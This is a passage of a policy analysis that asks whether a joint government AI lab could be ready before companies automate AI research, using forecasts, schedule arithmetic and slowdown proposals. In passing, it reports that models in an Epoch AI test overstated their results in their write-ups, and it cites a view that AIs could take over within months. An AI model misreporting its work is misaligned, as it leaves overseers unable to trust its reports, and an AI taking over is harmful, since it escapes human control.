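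AI company leaders have predicted progress better than their critics usually admit. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated it. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's goal, counting from September 2026, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This estimate is crude because Todd's ratio comes from predictions over much shorter periods.

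Other informed people's forecasts vary fairly widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same post reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months.

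Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats Top-Expert-Dominating AI as superintelligence and argues that we can infer little from faster AI research about when it will arrive. An AI that excelled at AI research might still lack data from other kinds of work, and collecting those data could take years. If so, a joint lab that opened after companies had automated AI research might still have time to influence what they built next.

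### How fast AI research is moving

The assessment that changed so many forecasts came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

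Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI again.)

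The estimate could easily be wrong, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

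The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The same technique may have caused a one-time increase in each company's rate of improvement. If so, Anthropic's new pace might be steady, and it would be a mistake to assume that progress will keep accelerating.

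Data from OpenAI suggest an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, from February 2026.

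Some of this may come from a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research almost at once. The arithmetic makes this quite plausible. If loss fell at the old rate for three and a quarter years and at the new rate for nine months, the average over all four years would be about 0.047 a year, only twice the old rate. A few more months of data should help test this explanation, because gains from a backlog would run out.

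OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept many of the hardest for themselves. The doubling in seven months is impressive, but agents that complete fewer than half of these two-to-four-hour tasks unaided are still some way from replacing a research team.

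*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test that Epoch AI ran in October. Models were asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models hadn't seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

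This tested one method, and stronger models have appeared since. In November, Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

These results are compatible with METR's. AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the good ideas. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to supply the ideas too. The November forecasts therefore depend on models becoming much more inventive during 2027, and the test results so far don't show whether they will.

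### Three schedules for a joint lab

The time from political decision to first trained model is

*T* = *N* + *E* + *B* + *H* + *R* − *O*,

where *N* is negotiation, *E* is entry into force, *B* is build-out, *H* is hiring, *R* is the training run and *O* is the time saved by doing several of these at once. The table assumes that leaders decide on 1 January 2027. Everything except the last row is in months.

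| | New treaty and new site | Interim arrangement with a contracted company | Takeover of existing labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation or legislation | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Entry into force | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Build-out or transfer | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| Hiring and vetting | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| First training run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlap | −18 | −3 | −3 |
| **Total** | **59** | **19** | **16** |
| First model ready | December 2031 | August 2028 | May 2028 |

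The training run takes four months in every column. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate three to four months for the largest runs. The four-month figure is for a model of ordinary frontier size and excludes later training and safety tests, which could add months.

In the **new treaty and new site** scenario, talks take about as long as Intelsat's did, and ratification takes as long as CERN's. The first building opens 22 months after planning starts, the same pace as at Abilene. A preparatory commission chooses a site and places orders during the last six months of ratification, which shortens the total by the same amount. The lab does all its hiring during construction, which saves another 12 months.

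In a faster case, governments would sign after 12 months and let construction start immediately. Building the site as fast as Colossus 2 would bring the total to 30 months. An 18-month dispute over the site, like ITER's, would raise the total to 77 months.

**Interim arrangement with a contracted company.** Talks take half as long as Intelsat's because the founders start from a draft and leave the hardest questions for later. The agreement binds them when they sign. The contractor already has chips and staff, so the project needs only three months to secure the site and vet people. Governments have already passed the spending laws they need. The total would fall to 13 months if the talks took only six, and would be 31 if they took 24.

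**Takeover of existing labs.** Congress passes an emergency law in six months, and no court suspends it. Transferring control of the labs and connecting their computers takes another six months, and most of the researchers stay. Allies negotiate at the same time and join after 12 months, so the project is only American at first. A voluntary merger under extreme pressure might take three months to agree on and three to carry out, for a total of 10 months. If owners and courts held it up for two years, the total would be 34 months.

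All three central estimates fall after the end of 2027, and even the two faster ones fall after OpenAI's target of March 2028. The most optimistic takeover would finish in November 2027, which is still later than the dates from some of Lifland and colleagues' methods.

Forecasts are uncertain, so it helps to turn these totals into probabilities. Suppose there is a constant chance each month that a company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a 50% chance that one does so within *m* months. Then the chance that the joint project trains its model first is 0.5^(*T*/*m*).

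| Even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by | New treaty | Interim arrangement | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| End of 2030 | 43% | 76% | 79% |
| End of 2035 | 68% | 89% | 90% |

Assuming a constant monthly chance is a simplification, since progress may speed up or stall. But the gap between the treaty and the other routes is large enough that a different assumption probably wouldn't reverse it. The takeover's advantage over the interim arrangement is small and depends on the guess that Congress can act in six months.

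The date of the first model may also matter less if the project's main purpose is to control dangerous development, because that can begin before the project has a model of its own. A contractor could give governments a say over its existing models and planned training runs as soon as they signed a contract, after 12 months, and a takeover could do so after six months.

### Catching up with models nobody outside has seen

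A new lab has to match the frontier at the time its model is ready, and that frontier will be well beyond the one that existed when governments decided to start the lab. It also has to match models that companies haven't released.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss data show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, then a further gap to its next internal model. If the companies keep future frontier models internal, a joint lab could match every public model and still be far behind without knowing it.

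Suppose the new lab opens with a model six months behind the best public one, and the best internal model is another four months ahead. The real gap *G* is ten months of progress at the old pace. If the lab makes *s* months of progress each month and the leaders make *v*, it catches up after

*G* / (*s* − *v*) months.

Newcomers can sometimes move faster than the leaders because they know which ideas worked. A joint lab moving at 1.5 times the old pace would catch leaders moving at the old pace in 20 months. But if the leaders are moving at twice the old pace, as METR estimates Anthropic is, the lab would fall another half month behind every month.

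A strong open-weight model would reduce the starting gap. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on a widely used index in October. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Members would have to be comfortable building on a Chinese model that might have hidden flaws. They also could not use it to judge how far ahead the labs' internal models were.

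Even with a good model to start from, the lab would need better data to improve it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. Still, the result suggests that a joint project negotiating with a company should ask for its datasets as well as its code and weights.

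AIs that can do research could also help a new lab, which might rent them if it couldn't recruit enough people. That would remove one of its main disadvantages. But the leading companies would have good reasons not to sell a competitor access to their best AI researchers, and they would probably have better ones by the time they were willing to.

Contracting or taking over a leading lab avoids much of the catch-up problem because the project starts with that lab's internal models. The project could still fall behind if another lab stayed outside it and kept training models.

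### Preparing now and acting after a crisis

MacAskill's main answer to the political difficulty is to design the project before leaders want it. Forethought argues that some event could suddenly change political opinion, and that leaders might then quickly set up whatever plan was available. Preparation could make that plan better and faster to carry out.

Most of the time saved would come from shorter negotiations. If governments had a finished draft, a chosen contractor and the spending laws already in place, talks might take three months instead of 12. The interim route would then take ten months, and governments would have a say over the contractor's work after three months.

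A prepared file would need at least:

- a treaty that takes effect on signature, with a rule for leaving
- a contract covering weights, methods, datasets and compute
- a list of secure buildings with enough power and chips
- a small staff who already have security clearances
- a decision about what happens to labs that don't get the contract.

None of this requires governments to agree that AGI is near. CERN's preparations were cheap, and a team that only wrote drafts and kept lists would cost far less than a laboratory.

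The plans would also need regular updates. MacAskill's compute threshold looked too high within a year. Plans left without updates for two years might name the wrong companies and set limits that covered hardly anything.

For this reply to work, the crisis has to be frightening enough to change politics but mild enough that governments can still control AI afterwards. With good preparation, it also has to come at least three months before the most dangerous development, and preferably ten. If Christiano is right that AIs could take over within six to 12 months, there is very little time for such a warning.

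Leaders would also have to choose a joint lab over other responses when the crisis came. A frightened American president might find it easier to nationalise a lab, and frightened voters might want a ban. A draft prepared in advance would improve the joint lab's chances, but supporters of nationalisation or a ban could prepare drafts too.

### Starting on existing compute

A lab that rents chips or borrows public machines can skip most of the build-out. This shortens the schedule less than it might seem, because negotiation and hiring then become the slowest steps.

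If the lab is created by treaty and an interim body rents computers and hires people during ratification, the model is ready after 40 months, in May 2030. Talks take 24 of those months, hiring takes 12 and training takes four. This is 19 months sooner than waiting for a new site. If a quick interim agreement replaces the treaty, the model is ready after 28 months, in May 2029. That is still nine months longer than hiring an existing company, because the company brings its own researchers.

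So this reply holds only if skilled people join quickly and owners rent out enough chips, on terms that let the lab keep them until it has finished. The lab may need more chips than a single training run would use. Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and a lab with one borrowed cluster would have to stop most of its experiments whenever it trained a large model.

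If companies automate AI research in 2027, though, renting wouldn't be enough to make a new lab matter in time.

### Slowing everyone else

The case for a halt rests partly on giving a joint lab more time by slowing companies down. If a milestone is *m* months away at the current pace and a project takes *T* months, frontier progress has to slow to *m*/*T* of that pace for the project to be ready by then. For a milestone 12 months away, that is 75% of the current pace for the takeover, 63% for the interim arrangement and 20% for the treaty. These figures assume that the slowdown begins on the day of the decision. If it began six months later, the milestone would be only six months away at the current pace, while the interim arrangement would still need 13 months, so the pace would have to fall to 46%.

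A slowdown of a quarter or a third seems more achievable than a complete halt, and leading companies have begun to discuss how to measure a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied for Anthropic with its own loss data and argued that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

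Limiting loss has a serious weakness, because loss covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously through later training and reasoning. A loss limit set in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress. The limit is also harder to apply across several companies than within one, because different datasets and ways of dividing up text produce different scores.

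In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other proposals. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) They worry that companies could game it, for example by making a model bad at predicting the letter Z, which would worsen its score without making it much less capable. They see loss limits as one part of a broader system.

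A slowdown helps a joint lab only if every leading company takes part in the slowdown, someone can verify compliance, and it lasts until the lab is ready. If competition law allowed it, companies could agree among themselves faster than governments could write a treaty, but they would also find it easier to stop complying. A joint lab that trained at full speed during the slowdown would need to justify its exemption.

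### If the lab matters only on longer timelines

The least ambitious response is to build the joint lab in case companies don't automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, and accept that it may be too late if they do. There is a substantial chance that they won't. Mowshowitz thinks it slightly more likely than not that there will be no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and warns against both plans that fail if events take longer and plans that assume plenty of time.

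On this view, a project should start cheaply and avoid spending most of its money on chips that will be out of date before it can use them. It could hire a core team, study modest-sized models and improve its security while negotiations over a permanent arrangement continued. It would then be ready to expand if progress slowed. If progress didn't slow, governments would have lost relatively little money and would have some people who understood frontier AI.

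Supporters would have to believe that joint control will still be worth having in the 2030s. That is easier to believe if Tadepalli is right about the step from automated research to superintelligence, because the most important decisions might come years after companies stop needing human researchers. It is harder to believe if one company's lead has become permanent by then.

They would also have to avoid making the short-timeline case worse. A joint lab that announced it was racing to the frontier could encourage companies to hurry, and a lab with weak security could leak whatever it learned. A lab due to open in 2031 would do nothing about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI already have. Governments that treated the lab as their whole AI policy might neglect measures that could work within a year, such as inspecting companies' internal models.
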